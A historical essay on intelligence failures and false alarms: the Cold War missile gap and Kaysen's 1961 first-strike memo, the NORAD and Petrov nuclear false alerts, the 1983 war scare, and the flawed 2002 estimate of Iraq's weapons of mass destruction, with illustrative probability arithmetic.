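Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had encouraged the American error. In February 1959 he announced that his country had "organized the mass production of intercontinental ballistic missiles". CIA analysts who reviewed such statements that June accepted mass production as fact.

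Khrushchev boasted about his missiles during his first campaign over Berlin, when he had given the Western powers six months to settle Germany's status. His motives are partly a guess, but he probably hoped that fear of the missiles would win concessions. Boasting was also cheaper than deploying a cumbersome missile that he meant to replace. If he did want concessions, the boast gained him little at first, because NATO held together and the deadline passed without a settlement.

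In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet military intelligence colonel spying for the CIA and the British, told them that the missile gap was a hoax. He said Khrushchev wanted to look as though he had a tremendous ICBM program when he had practically none. Penkovsky's word alone could not settle the matter, and he also said the Soviets would have many missiles in time.

### Corona and the September 1961 estimate

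The firmest evidence came from Corona, a secret American program of satellites that photographed the ground and dropped their film to earth. In August 1960 the first fully successful mission returned more usable photography of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights combined. The early pictures were coarse and gave no direct evidence on missile deployment. By the summer of 1961 the pictures were better, and photo interpreters could compare suspected sites with the very similar installations at the test range.

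This allowed analysts to rule out suspected sites. By September they had good coverage of more than half of the territory where ICBM sites were most likely, and many suspected sites had turned out to hold no missiles. They identified only five confirmed or possible complexes, two of them in places nobody had suspected. In the NIE of 21 September the agencies put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers. The Air Force dissented again, maintaining that the Soviets had had about 50 since mid-1961 and were a serious threat to American nuclear forces.

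The actual missile gap favored the United States. The American Prospect (1994) gives the United States 185 ICBMs in mid-1961, which is probably too many. A White House memo from that September lists 189 ballistic missiles of all kinds for the following months, including 80 on Polaris submarines and 30 shorter-range Jupiters. That would leave 79 ICBMs, compared with four Soviet launchers.

The Soviets were stronger in medium-range missiles. The same NIE estimated that they had 250 to 300 launchers for these missiles, most of them within range of Western Europe.

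### The first-strike study

Carl Kaysen, an economist on the White House staff, wrote the memo, and the lower count made its main proposal conceivable. In June 1961 Khrushchev set a new deadline for a German settlement, and in August the East Germans built the Berlin Wall. In *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin*, Kaysen (1961) asked what the United States would do if it lost a ground battle over access to the city. The existing war plan called for bombing Soviet, Chinese and East European targets together. According to the plan's own figures, the full attack would kill 54 percent of the Soviet population.

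Kaysen sketched a smaller attack with these elements:

- There would be 88 aiming points, of which 46 were bombers' home bases, 26 were staging bases, and 16 covered at most eight missile sites with two points each.
- At least 41 bombers would have to reach their first targets within 15 minutes of one another. To allow for losing a quarter of them on the way, the United States would send 55.
- The bombers would fly in low to avoid radar, and the first raid would probably kill between 500,000 and a million people.
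- The United States would hold back most of its weapons and threaten Soviet cities with them to deter retaliation.

He admitted that the raid might fail, because there could be more missile sites, only four of the eight could yet be targeted, and some Soviet bombers or submarines might escape. But a raid on this scale would have made no sense against the 150 or so launchers the CIA had forecast a year earlier. The better estimate made a Soviet surprise attack look less likely and an American one look more feasible.

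The memo also discussed what would happen if a false alarm sent SAC's bombers toward the Soviet Union and they were then recalled. The first wave would need about eight hours on the ground before it could take off again. Kaysen worried that, once the bombers were in the air, American leaders would resist concluding that the alarm was false, because turning back would leave the United States weaker in the middle of a crisis.

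*New Documents from the Kennedy Administration* (Burr, 2001) reports that on 19 September Kennedy's military adviser sent the Joint Chiefs of Staff questions about limited first strikes and false alarms that evidently reflected the president's concerns. The next day SAC's commander, General Thomas Power, told Kennedy that he doubted the new low count, and recommended striking first if nuclear war became inevitable. In October the chairman of the Joint Chiefs defended the existing plan, which Burr reads as a tacit rejection of Kaysen's. In a 1986 interview summarized by Digital Commonwealth's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age* (1986), Kaysen said that he and his collaborator Henry Rowen had never encouraged anyone to adopt the idea, although his memo had asked the military to prepare plans for it.

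### Gilpatric's speech, the build-up and Cuba

On 21 October 1961 Deputy Defense Secretary Roswell Gilpatric, with Kennedy's approval, told a business audience that the United States did not have to take Soviet boasts about ICBMs at face value. He added that any enemy who provoked American retaliation would commit "an act of self-destruction". He did not reveal the numbers, but the columnist Joseph Alsop had already published leaked figures in September. The speech made Khrushchev's missile bluff useless, but it cannot have caused his retreat over Berlin, because he had dropped his deadline there four days earlier.

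Khrushchev's bluff helped to produce an American build-up, the opposite of what he wanted. After the Soviet ICBM test and Sputnik, the American government started or sped up about a dozen strategic weapons programs at once. Some of the spending was arguably justified however many missiles the Soviets had, since missiles on submarines or in hardened shelters are difficult to destroy in a surprise attack. It's hard to say how much smaller the build-up would have been with accurate estimates of Soviet forces.

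In 1962 Khrushchev sent medium-range missiles to Cuba. Historians disagree about how much the exposure of his bluff about Soviet missile strength influenced the decision. He had plenty of missiles that could not reach the United States from Soviet soil and very few that could, so basing some in Cuba was a quick way to put more of them within range. But he also wanted to protect Fidel Castro's government from an American invasion, and the missile counts don't establish how much each motive mattered.

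The Soviets later built a large ICBM force. CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development* faults the NIEs of the 1960s for underestimating how much Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match or exceed American missile deployments, a complaint that later contributed to demands for the outside review known as Team B.

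## False alarms of nuclear attack and the war scare of 1983

By the 1970s the Soviet Union had the large missile force that Khrushchev had only boasted of. A Soviet ICBM needed about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and a missile fired from a submarine offshore could need much less. The United States therefore built a network of satellites, radars and computers to detect an attack while the missiles were still in the air. The officers watching it had only minutes to decide whether a warning was real, whereas analysts had taken about four years to correct the mistaken belief in a missile gap.

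### Confirming a warning with two kinds of sensor

Satellites watched for the infrared radiation from a burning rocket motor, and ground radars then tracked the missile itself. A Senate report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), calls this "dual phenomenology" because the two kinds of sensor respond to different physical phenomena. Something that causes a false alarm in one will probably not cause one in the other. In 1960 a radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon and generated a report of a missile attack, but the moon does not look like rocket exhaust to an infrared sensor.

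Some rough arithmetic shows how much this can help. Suppose that the satellites and the radars each produce ten false alarms a year, that each alarm lasts ten minutes, and that the alarms are unrelated. A radar alarm overlaps with a given satellite alarm only if it starts within ten minutes of it, before or after. That is a window of 20 minutes in a year of 525,600. Ten alarms of each kind make 100 possible pairs, so the expected number of overlaps is 100 × 20 / 525,600 a year, or about one every 260 years. These figures are invented, and the result holds only if the alarms really are independent. If all the data pass through one computer, a single fault there can produce two matching false alarms. (A rule that required two kinds of evidence before a strike on an AI project would have the same weakness.)

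Checking a satellite warning against radar also takes time. Radars would detect an ICBM several minutes after the satellites did, and by then missiles launched from submarines might be about to destroy the command posts.

Because the satellites had to be sensitive enough to detect every launch, they also detected many other things. When a detection needed evaluating, the duty officers at four command posts held a missile display conference. In 1979 they held 1,544 routine ones and another 78 to evaluate possible threats to North America. If a threat still seemed possible, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior officers. The military held four of these in 1979 and the first half of 1980. The last stage was a missile attack conference, which would have included the president. As of October 1980, the military had never held one.

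One of the four threat assessment conferences took place on 3 October 1979, after a radar mistook a falling rocket body for a missile launched from a submarine off Oregon. At four in the morning the Pentagon telephoned Colonel William Odom, military assistant to the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), Odom found the call "chilling" and wondered how to use his "remaining four or five minutes".

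### The simulated attack of 9 November 1979

Five weeks later, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the joint US–Canadian headquarters in Colorado, showed about 1,400 incoming Soviet missiles. The same picture appeared in the Pentagon and at the headquarters of the Strategic Air Command (SAC), the US bomber and missile command. Ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which the president would direct a nuclear war, but the president was not aboard.

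Officers began to doubt the warning within a minute. Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained why in a report to President Jimmy Carter, which Odom (1979) forwarded to Brzezinski in *NORAD False Alarm*. The display showed more than 200 missiles coming from submarines, but the satellites and radars were working normally and had detected nothing. SAC and the Pentagon could see this because they received some sensor data directly, bypassing NORAD's computers. Brown wrote that officials had conclusively judged the attack spurious in less than six minutes. According to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*, NORAD took eight minutes to assess that no attack was under way.

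Accounts differ more seriously about what American nuclear forces did. Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association, says that the bomber and missile forces went on full alert, and the Union of Concerned Scientists says that bomber crews boarded their planes. Brown told Carter that nobody had activated any nuclear-armed aircraft or ordered a higher alert for any nuclear force. His account deserves considerable weight because he wrote it within two weeks of the incident and from official reports, but he also wanted to reassure the president.

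Newspapers reported that someone had loaded a training tape by mistake. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls that a distortion. NORAD was testing software on its warning computers with a simulated Soviet attack, and the simulation somehow got into the live display. Investigators could not reproduce the failure, and NORAD's commander still didn't know months later whether a person or the computer had caused it. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for such tests but had not been given the money. Afterwards, GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) reports, NORAD got a test facility away from the command post. (GAO was the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress.)

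Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, wrote to Carter that the false alert was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Odom, in *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, dismissed the message as the start of a propaganda campaign that could affect a coming NATO decision on nuclear missiles in Europe. The American reply called Brezhnev's message "inaccurate and unacceptable". Marshal Shulman, a State Department adviser, thought that the Soviets had reason to worry and that his own government was complacent about false alerts. Odom may have been right about the propaganda, but Brezhnev could also have been frightened by the false alert.

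### The faulty chip of June 1980

At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, SAC's display showed two missiles coming from submarines, and the count quickly jumped to 200. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another memo from Brown to Carter, gives times for what followed:

- In less than two minutes, SAC ordered its bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines.
- After six minutes, SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles.
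- After 12 minutes, the Pentagon's display showed 200 missiles. Shortly afterwards it showed 220 ICBMs, all of which had supposedly landed already.
- After 32 minutes, the threat assessment conference ended, and SAC called off its alert a minute later.

Officers at all the command posts had concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. According to Hart and Goldwater, they did so because the sensors had detected no missiles, the numbers did not follow the sequence of a real attack, and the numbers differed between command posts. NORAD's own screen, which got its data by another route, showed nothing. Even so, the airborne command post for US forces in the Pacific took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed there was no threat.

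The alarm came from a message that NORAD constantly sent to the other command posts to check the communication lines. The message had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. A faulty 46-cent chip was changing some of the zeros to twos. On 6 June, while NORAD was running the system to find the fault, it caused another false alarm, and SAC's crews started their engines again.

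NORAD then changed the format so that routine messages no longer had a field for the number of missiles. SAC's duty officer had been under orders to alert the bombers at any sign of attack. Now, under most conditions, he would compare NORAD's data with data directly from the sensors.

Political scientist Scott Sagan, as summarized by the National Security Archive, criticizes officials for blaming cheap chips and individual mistakes when the command system had deeper design faults. The message format is evidence for his argument. A broken chip could produce a false warning of a Soviet attack only because NORAD's routine message was an attack warning filled with zeros.

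Robert Gates, a former CIA director, tells a story in his memoirs that is probably about this alarm. Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say that there were 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from telephoning Carter when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches. Gates mentions exercise tapes, which would place the call in November 1979, and the National Security Archive's 2012 account gives that date. Kimball puts it on 3 June 1980, which fits the story better because of the hour and because the count that night rose from 2 to 200 and then to 2,020. If the story is accurate, a warning that the duty officers already distrusted came close to reaching the president.

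Brown also feared that after so many false alarms, officers might ignore a real one. Hart and Goldwater could not say whether the command posts would have coped if a real attack had followed the stray data, but they concluded that the United States had not been close to nuclear war. Sagan replies that the alarms came at fairly good moments, and that officers would have been more nervous during a Soviet missile test or a political crisis.

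### Stanislav Petrov and the satellite alarm of 26 September 1983

The next false alarm came from the Soviet warning system, during a crisis. On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner, killing all 269 people aboard. NATO was also about to deploy American missiles in West Germany, and Soviet leaders feared these could reach them within minutes.

On the night of 26 September, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a command center near Moscow that received data from warning satellites. The system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. An ICBM would take about half an hour to arrive, but Petrov's superiors needed most of that time themselves, so he had only a few minutes to tell them whether the warning was genuine.

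In interviews years later, Stanislav Petrov gave several reasons for deciding that the warning was false. He expected a country starting a nuclear war to launch hundreds of missiles, because the five that the system had reported would leave the Soviet Union able to retaliate with nearly everything it had. The satellite system was new, and he did not entirely trust it. Soviet ground radars also showed nothing, though this was weak evidence at first, because missiles from the United States would not yet have come within their range. He reported a malfunction, though he was not sure there had been one. The usual explanation is that the satellite's infrared sensors mistook sunlight reflected off high clouds for rocket exhaust.

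A retired Soviet general confirmed in the 1990s that the alarm had happened, but the evidence for Petrov's reasoning is his own account. The Conversation's *How the world reached the brink of nuclear war* says he broke protocol by not informing his superiors, whereas Petrov said he telephoned them and reported a false alarm. The article also says he averted "a panicked retaliation", but nobody knows what his superiors or the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, would have done if he had reported a real attack. Petrov had no power to launch anything, and the officers above him could still have waited to see whether radar confirmed the attack.

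### The Norwegian research rocket of January 1995

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a research rocket from an island off northern Norway to study the northern lights. To Russian radar operators, it looked like an American missile fired from a submarine. An attack with one missile made little sense, for much the same reason Petrov had given. But Russian planners had considered that an enemy might explode a single warhead high above Russia to blind its radars before a larger attack.

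A missile launched from a submarine in those waters could have reached Russia in about ten minutes. The warning reached President Boris Yeltsin, and for the first time an aide activated the briefcase through which a Russian president can authorize a nuclear launch. The radar crews tracked the rocket until they could tell it was heading away from Russia. It came down near Spitsbergen, in the Arctic, about 24 minutes after launch.

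Norway had told the Russian government about the launch weeks in advance, but nobody had passed the notice to the radar crews. Yeltsin announced the next day that he had used the briefcase, but we can't infer from this how worried he was. He was fighting an unpopular war in Chechnya and may have been glad to look vigilant. Relations with Washington were also good enough that a surprise attack would have seemed very unlikely.

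### Operation RYAN

In each of these four alarms, officers could compare a warning with evidence from another source. Operation RYAN, a Soviet intelligence program named after the Russian for "nuclear missile attack", relied on reports from people, which were harder to check. It began in 1981 under Andropov, then chairman of the KGB, the Soviet security service. In a secret speech, he told his officers that their main objective was "not to miss the military preparations of the enemy". The National Security Archive (2018) published the text from a KGB archive in Ukraine.

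Much of what historians know about RYAN's daily working comes from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was spying for Britain. According to him, Moscow sent its stations abroad a list of indicators that a Western first strike was coming. Officers were to watch for these signs, among others:

- lights burning late in government buildings
- unusual movements by the officials who would take part in the decision
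- drives to collect blood
- government contacts with bankers and church leaders

A government preparing for nuclear war would almost certainly have people working late, but people work late for many other reasons, so a count of lighted windows means little without a record of how many are lit on an ordinary night. Moscow also misunderstood the countries it was watching. For example, it wanted to know if the price paid to blood donors had gone up, even though British donors were unpaid.

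Gordievsky said that he and his colleagues in London did not believe an attack was coming. They reported signs of one anyway, because Moscow had asked for them and an officer who found none might look careless. Moscow took the reports as evidence that the danger was real and asked for more.

This can distort an estimate badly. Suppose that Moscow begins with a 1 percent belief that an attack is coming, and treats each report as twice as likely if there is an attack as if there is not. Five such reports, taken as independent, multiply the odds by 2⁵, or 32, from 1:99 to 32:99. The probability rises from 1 percent to about 24 percent. But if officers would send the same reports in either case, each one should multiply the odds by 1, and the probability should stay where it was. (The figures are again invented.)

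It is uncertain how far RYAN had progressed by the autumn of 1983. Miles (2020), in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, argues that it was nowhere near operational by November. Andropov's speech is consistent with this, since it proves that the KGB had been given the task but not that it had a working system. If Miles is right, Gordievsky may still have described the London office accurately, but its reports would have had less effect on Soviet leaders than the story implies.

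### Able Archer 83

In early November 1983 NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise in which headquarters staff practiced the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. Miles (2021), in *The Mythical War Scare of 1983*, describes the exercise's scenario, in which war began among the superpowers' clients in Yemen, spread to Syria and Iran, and led to the Soviet capture of Yugoslavia, Finland and Norway. Such an exercise could in principle conceal preparations for a real attack. Documents that the National Security Archive published in 2018 include warnings at Politburo level that autumn about the risk of war from NATO exercises.

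The Week's *Newly declassified documents reveal how America missed a major nuclear war scare* reports that the Soviets reacted by raising readiness throughout their armed forces and suspending air traffic, which probably means military flights. Soviet aircraft in East Germany also stood on 24-hour alert with nuclear weapons, according to Nukewatch's *Newly Released Documents Shed Light on 1983 Nuclear War Scare with Soviets*, a reposted Washington Post article.

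American intelligence officers saw only some of this. Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, an intelligence officer with the US Air Force in Europe, later wrote that the lack of flying "could always be explained". Overhead photographs did not show fully armed MiG-23 fighters at a base in East Germany until 9 November, a week after Soviet flights had stopped. Perroots advised against raising the American alert level in response. The Soviet alert ended when the exercise did, on 11 November.

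### How close the 1983 scare came to war

American analysts mostly thought the Soviets were pretending. According to the National Security Archive, the CIA judged in December 1983 that Moscow was "playing up the 'war danger'" and did not expect a military confrontation soon. Two secret American reviews in 1984 reached a similar view, even though the CIA had seen Gordievsky's evidence, as The National Interest's *In 1983, Russia and America Came to the Brink* points out.

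In 1990 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, which oversees the intelligence agencies for the White House, disagreed with them. Its report, according to one of its authors, concluded that Soviet leaders had genuinely believed the United States was planning a first strike. The board wrote that Washington might have unintentionally put its relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger". The National Security Archive (2015), which had spent 12 years seeking the report's release, says it shows that the war scare was real.

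The National Interest's *In 1983, America and Russia Almost Slipped Into a Nuclear War* reports that the board interviewed more than 75 officials, all of them American or British. The board's account of what Soviet leaders believed was therefore indirect, and it gave weight to Gordievsky's reports. Miles finds that the Warsaw Pact's own observers were not worried by Able Archer, but the commanders of nuclear forces might have seen the exercise differently. The Soviet documents published since 2018 describe intelligence officers, soldiers and Politburo members who feared an attack "to varying degrees".

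The Soviet alert is strong evidence that some people in Moscow were alarmed, but much weaker evidence that anyone was about to start a war. SAC's crews had started their engines twice in June 1980, when nobody in Washington was thinking of attacking. It seems fairly likely that some Soviet commanders thought a surprise attack was possible and took precautions against it, but the published evidence does not show that Soviet leaders considered striking first. Perroots's decision not to recommend a matching alert still mattered, because such an alert would have given Soviet officers real American preparations to report.

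## Iraq's weapons of mass destruction, 2002–2003

US intelligence agencies underestimated Iraq's nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programs before the 1991 Gulf War and overestimated them before the 2003 Iraq War. In October 2002 they judged that Saddam Hussein, Iraq's ruler, had chemical and biological weapons and was reviving his nuclear program. American and British troops invaded in March 2003. The Iraq Survey Group (ISG), which then searched the country, found only chemical weapons left over from before 1991.

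Of the sources used here, the WMD Commission's *Case Study* has the most detailed account of the error. It is the Iraq chapter of the commission's 2005 report to President George W. Bush. Charles Robb, a former senator, and Laurence Silberman, a judge, chaired the commission. Its members and staff read the classified evidence and interviewed hundreds of current and former intelligence officials.

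### The underestimate of 1991 and its effect on analysts

In November 1990 the American agencies judged that Iraq probably would not have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, because they had not detected a coordinated program to build one. After the Gulf War, inspectors and defectors revealed that Iraq had been trying several ways of enriching uranium. The agencies concluded that it had been "much closer to a weapon than virtually anyone expected".

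They had been wrong about biological weapons too. Before the 1991 Gulf War they thought Iraq might have made up to 1,000 liters of biological agent. After Hussein Kamil, Saddam's son-in-law and the former head of his weapons programs, defected in 1995, Iraq admitted to having made 30,165 liters and loaded some of it into bombs and missile warheads.

Analysts had reasonably concluded that Iraq was good at hiding things, so it was hard for them to learn anything from a search that found nothing. In 1997 they estimated that Iraq would need five to seven years to make enough material for a bomb, and admitted they did not know whether it had started. UN inspections ended in 1998 after Saddam blocked the inspectors' work. At the end of 2000 the agencies still had no firm evidence of a revived nuclear program and few ways of getting any. After 1998 the CIA had no dedicated sources of its own in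 Iraq reporting on weapons of mass destruction. By 2002 some analysts feared a surprise like the one in 1991.

In a memorandum on Iraq's supposed mobile biological weapons plants, the CIA told a senior official that "years of fruitless searches" by UN inspectors "indicate they are well hidden". But a failed search should never make an analyst more confident that the plants exist. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an analyst is 70 percent sure that Iraq has such plants, and that each search would have a 20 percent chance of finding them if they existed. After one failed search the analyst should be about 65 percent sure, and after five, about 43 percent. If Iraq could hide the plants perfectly, the figure would stay at 70 percent. Iraq's obstruction of the inspectors, however, could justify more confidence, because a government with something to hide is more likely to obstruct a search.

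### The October 2002 estimate

US intelligence agencies had never produced a National Intelligence Estimate devoted to Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. According to *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*, a chapter of the Senate intelligence committee's 2004 report, senators asked for one in September 2002, while Washington was already debating military action. They wanted it within three weeks, although an estimate on such a subject would normally take several months.

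The judgments and confidence levels below come from *Key Judgments [from October 2002 NIE]* (2002), the part of the estimate the White House later declassified, and the findings come from the WMD Commission.

| Judgment in October 2002 | Confidence | What the ISG found |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq has biological weapons | High | Iraq had destroyed its weapons, and probably its bulk agent, in 1991 and 1992 |
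| Iraq has chemical weapons | High | Iraq had destroyed its undeclared stockpile in 1991 |
| Iraq has missiles that exceed the UN range limit of 150 km | High | Correct |
| Iraq has no nuclear weapon yet but is likely to have one by 2007 to 2009 | Moderate | Iraq had not tried to revive the program after 1991 |

The agencies had low confidence in their judgments about when Saddam would use such weapons, whether he would secretly attack the United States, and whether he would share them with al-Qaeda. They were more confident about what Iraq had, but the case for a preventive war depended on both Iraq's weapons and Saddam's intentions.

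The estimate was 90 pages long, and some of its most important caveats were easy to miss. The agencies had told readers twice that Iraq was reviving its nuclear program before they admitted, on page 13, that they knew even less about the program than they had before the 1991 war.

### The aluminum tubes

The nuclear judgment depended mainly on Iraq's attempt to buy metal tubes. In March 2001 the agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy thousands of tubes made of a strong aluminum alloy, and they later obtained samples from a seized shipment. The CIA thought the tubes were for gas centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at high speed to concentrate the kind of uranium that can fuel a bomb. The Department of Energy, which employed the government's leading nuclear experts, thought they were for artillery rockets.

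The tubes had exactly the same dimensions as the tubes in an Iraqi 81-millimeter rocket, the Nasser 81. Iraq had told inspectors in 1996 that it used the alloy in that rocket, and the Energy Department had circulated the rocket's dimensions in August 2001. But the Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, which was responsible for knowing about conventional weapons, judged the tubes a poor choice for rockets. Its two main rocket analysts did not know the Nasser's dimensions. The CIA became more confident because the center agreed with it. In early September 2002, a CIA officer suggested getting the specifications of the Italian rocket from which Iraq had copied the Nasser, but the agency refused because it had already decided that the tubes were for centrifuges.

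All the agencies agreed that the tubes could work in a centrifuge, but tests at Oak Ridge National Laboratory suggested they would work badly. Iraq would need 10,000 to 14,000 centrifuges to produce enough uranium for one bomb a year. It was trying to buy enough tubes for 100,000 to 150,000 machines, far more than any country secretly seeking a bomb had run. The State Department's intelligence bureau (INR) found the quantity easier to explain if the tubes were for rockets. It also noticed that the Iraqis had made unusually little effort to hide the purchase.

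The CIA's suspicion had some basis, because Iraq had demanded tubes made more precisely than a simple rocket seemed to need. The ISG later found that Iraq had used less precise tubes in the same rockets. It concluded that engineers had tightened the specifications partly to look effective to a demanding boss. Analysts in Washington would have had difficulty guessing that motive.

The Energy Department disagreed with the CIA about the tubes but agreed that Iraq was reviving its nuclear program. It pointed to other purchases, such as magnets and balancing machines, and to reports that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa. The table lists the main positions.

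| Agency | Do the tubes indicate a nuclear program? | Is the other evidence enough without them? | Is Iraq reviving the program? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIA and Defense Intelligence Agency | Yes | No | Yes |
| Energy Department | No | Yes | Yes |
| State Department (INR) | No | No | No compelling case |

The key judgments reported the view of "most agencies" that the program was under way, and noted Energy's disagreement about the tubes. The CIA and Energy each rejected the main reason the other gave for its conclusion, but a reader of the key judgments could easily have thought that Energy was disputing only a detail. An Energy Department analyst later told the WMD Commission that nobody had put political pressure on the department, but that it had not wanted to come out before the war and say that Iraq wasn't reviving its program.

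### Curveball

Almost all the evidence for mobile biological weapons plants came from one man, an Iraqi chemical engineer codenamed Curveball who had sought asylum abroad. A foreign intelligence service questioned him and passed his claims to the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency, which circulated almost 100 reports from him between January 2000 and September 2001. The agency did not try to check whether he was reliable, because its officers considered themselves only a channel for his information. The foreign service would not let the CIA question him.

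People who dealt with Curveball had doubts early on:

- In May 2000 an American official met him and came away worried by his apparent hangover.
- In 2001 two foreign services pointed out that satellite pictures showed a wall across the path he said the mobile plants used. Analysts speculated that the Iraqis had put up a temporary wall to deceive satellites.
- In April 2002 another foreign service told the CIA that some of his behavior was typical of fabricators, though it was inclined to believe much of what he said.
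- In the autumn of 2002 a representative of the service that was handling him told a CIA division chief over lunch that Curveball had had a breakdown and might be making things up. The representative added that his service would deny this officially.

In December 2002 a CIA operations officer argued at a meeting that the agency should not rely on the source code-named Curveball. A biological weapons analyst replied that Curveball's reports were detailed and technically accurate, and that another source had corroborated them. The analyst's view prevailed, but Curveball could have learned the technical details from published material, and the supposed corroboration was thin. Three other people had each provided one report of mobile biological weapons plants. The Defense Intelligence Agency had declared one of them a fabricator in May 2002 but had not withdrawn his report, which ended up in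 the National Intelligence Estimate.

Colin Powell, the secretary of state, used Curveball's claims in his speech to the UN Security Council on 5 February 2003. He had spent days removing doubtful material, but nobody told him about the warnings. The division chief said he had warned George Tenet, the CIA's director, by telephone the night before the speech. Tenet denied that they had discussed Curveball. The Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a 'Curveball'* reported that Tenet and his deputy told the commission they did not recall receiving such warnings. The commission could not settle who was right, but it found that the criticism had become milder as it moved up the CIA's hierarchy and when officials put it in writing.

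After the invasion, investigators learned that Curveball had lost his job in 1995, the year he said the secret program began. He had described a 1998 accident at a plant, but travel records showed he was out of the country at the time. The CIA first questioned him in March 2004 and withdrew his reports that May. It suspected he had invented his story to get asylum.

### Chemical weapons and the satellite pictures

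The National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) said that Saddam probably had between 100 and 500 metric tons of chemical agents, "much of it added in the last year", but acknowledged having little specific information. Analysts calculated the size of the stockpile mostly from gaps in Iraq's accounts and its production capacity. Their claim that it was growing came largely from satellite pictures of ammunition depots, where they believed trucks were moving chemical munitions.

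The analysts had seen more trucks partly because the satellites were taking more pictures. The United States more than doubled its satellite coverage of suspected weapons sites between 2001 and 2002, and began regularly photographing depots it had neglected. Nobody had made the extent of this change clear to the analysts. If a satellite photographs a depot twice as often, it will record about twice as many truck movements even if traffic has not changed. A later review concluded that the trucks had probably been moving conventional supplies.

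Curveball affected this judgment too. A senior chemical weapons analyst told the WMD Commission that he and his colleagues had been "drifting" toward the view that Iraq had little of a chemical program. Then they read the reports about mobile biological plants and reasoned that a government hiding one kind of weapon was probably hiding the other. The two high-confidence judgments therefore supported each other less than they seemed to, because both depended partly on the same unreliable source.

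### Uranium from Niger

In late 2001 and early 2002, a foreign intelligence service reported to the CIA that Niger had agreed to sell Iraq 500 tons of yellowcake, a concentrated form of uranium ore. After Vice President Dick Cheney asked for more information, the CIA sent Joseph Wilson, a former ambassador with contacts in Niger, to investigate. A former prime minister told Wilson that he knew of no such contract. But he recalled that an Iraqi delegation had wanted to expand trade in 1999, which he had interpreted as interest in buying yellowcake. Someone who already believed in the deal could therefore read Wilson's report as support for it.

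The NIE mentioned Niger in its main text but left it out of the key judgments. INR's view that the claims about African uranium were "highly dubious" appeared in an annex, on page 84. Even if the claims had been true, it isn't clear how much they would have shown. According to the same estimate, Iraq already had about 500 tons of yellowcake and low-enriched uranium, which inspectors checked once a year. It lacked a way to enrich this material. The Department of Energy argued that a secret purchase would still have been a significant sign of Iraq's intentions.

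On 9 October 2002 an Italian journalist gave the American embassy in Rome what seemed to be documents about the sale. INR soon warned the other agencies that the documents might be fake, but the CIA's weapons analysts did not obtain copies for months. They kept answering officials' questions about the sale without mentioning INR's doubts. On 28 January 2003 Bush told Congress that the British government had learned of Iraqi attempts to buy uranium in Africa. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspected Iraq's nuclear sites, saw that the documents were forgeries as soon as it got them. One referred to "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", but that date was a Friday. The CIA withdrew the original reports in April, after the invasion had begun.

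Britain stood by its claim that Iraq had sought uranium from Africa. A 2004 inquiry under Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service, found the claim well founded because it came from separate intelligence about an Iraqi visit to Niger in 1999. The Iraq Survey Group found no evidence that Iraq had sought foreign uranium after 1991. The former head of Iraq's enrichment program told the group that the visit was to invite Niger's president to Baghdad. The British reports may have been genuine but wrong about the purpose of the trip.

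### The public version

Three days after the agencies finished the NIE, Tenet published an unclassified paper, *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002). Its key judgments were nearly identical to the NIE's, according to the Senate committee's *White Paper on Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs*. Small differences made the public paper sound more certain. The classified text began "We judge that Iraq has continued" its weapons programs, while the public paper began "Iraq has continued". The public paper's opening judgments also left out the agencies' statement to officials that they lacked specific information on many key aspects of the programs. The following week Congress voted to authorize the use of force.

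The WMD Commission attributed some of this to an ordinary drafting problem. The White House had asked for a public paper in May 2002, before anyone had asked for a classified estimate, so officials had two sets of drafts. Phrases such as "we assess" disappeared when they tried to make the two match.

The White House released parts of the classified estimate in July 2003. King (2003), a New York congressman defending Bush against his critics, put them in the Congressional Record as proof of the agencies' "consensus view" that Saddam was trying to revive his nuclear program. The excerpts included INR's dissent from that view.

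### Why Saddam kept up the ambiguity

The ISG, whose final report is named after its head, Charles Duelfer, attributed Saddam's behavior to two conflicting aims. He wanted the UN to lift its economic sanctions, which required him to disarm, but he also wanted Iran, Israel and his opponents at home to think he might still be dangerous. Chemical weapons had helped Iraq repel Iranian attacks in the 1980s, and he believed they had helped deter the Americans from marching on Baghdad in 1991.

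At first Saddam tried to declare some weapons and hide the rest. UN inspections were more thorough than he had expected, so in the summer of 1991 he had large quantities of undeclared weapons secretly destroyed. Iraq kept no proper record of the destruction and later could not prove it had happened. After Hussein Kamil defected, Iraq released a mass of hidden documents, but this only convinced the inspectors that there was more to find. Saddam also kept some ability to restart the programs after the sanctions ended.

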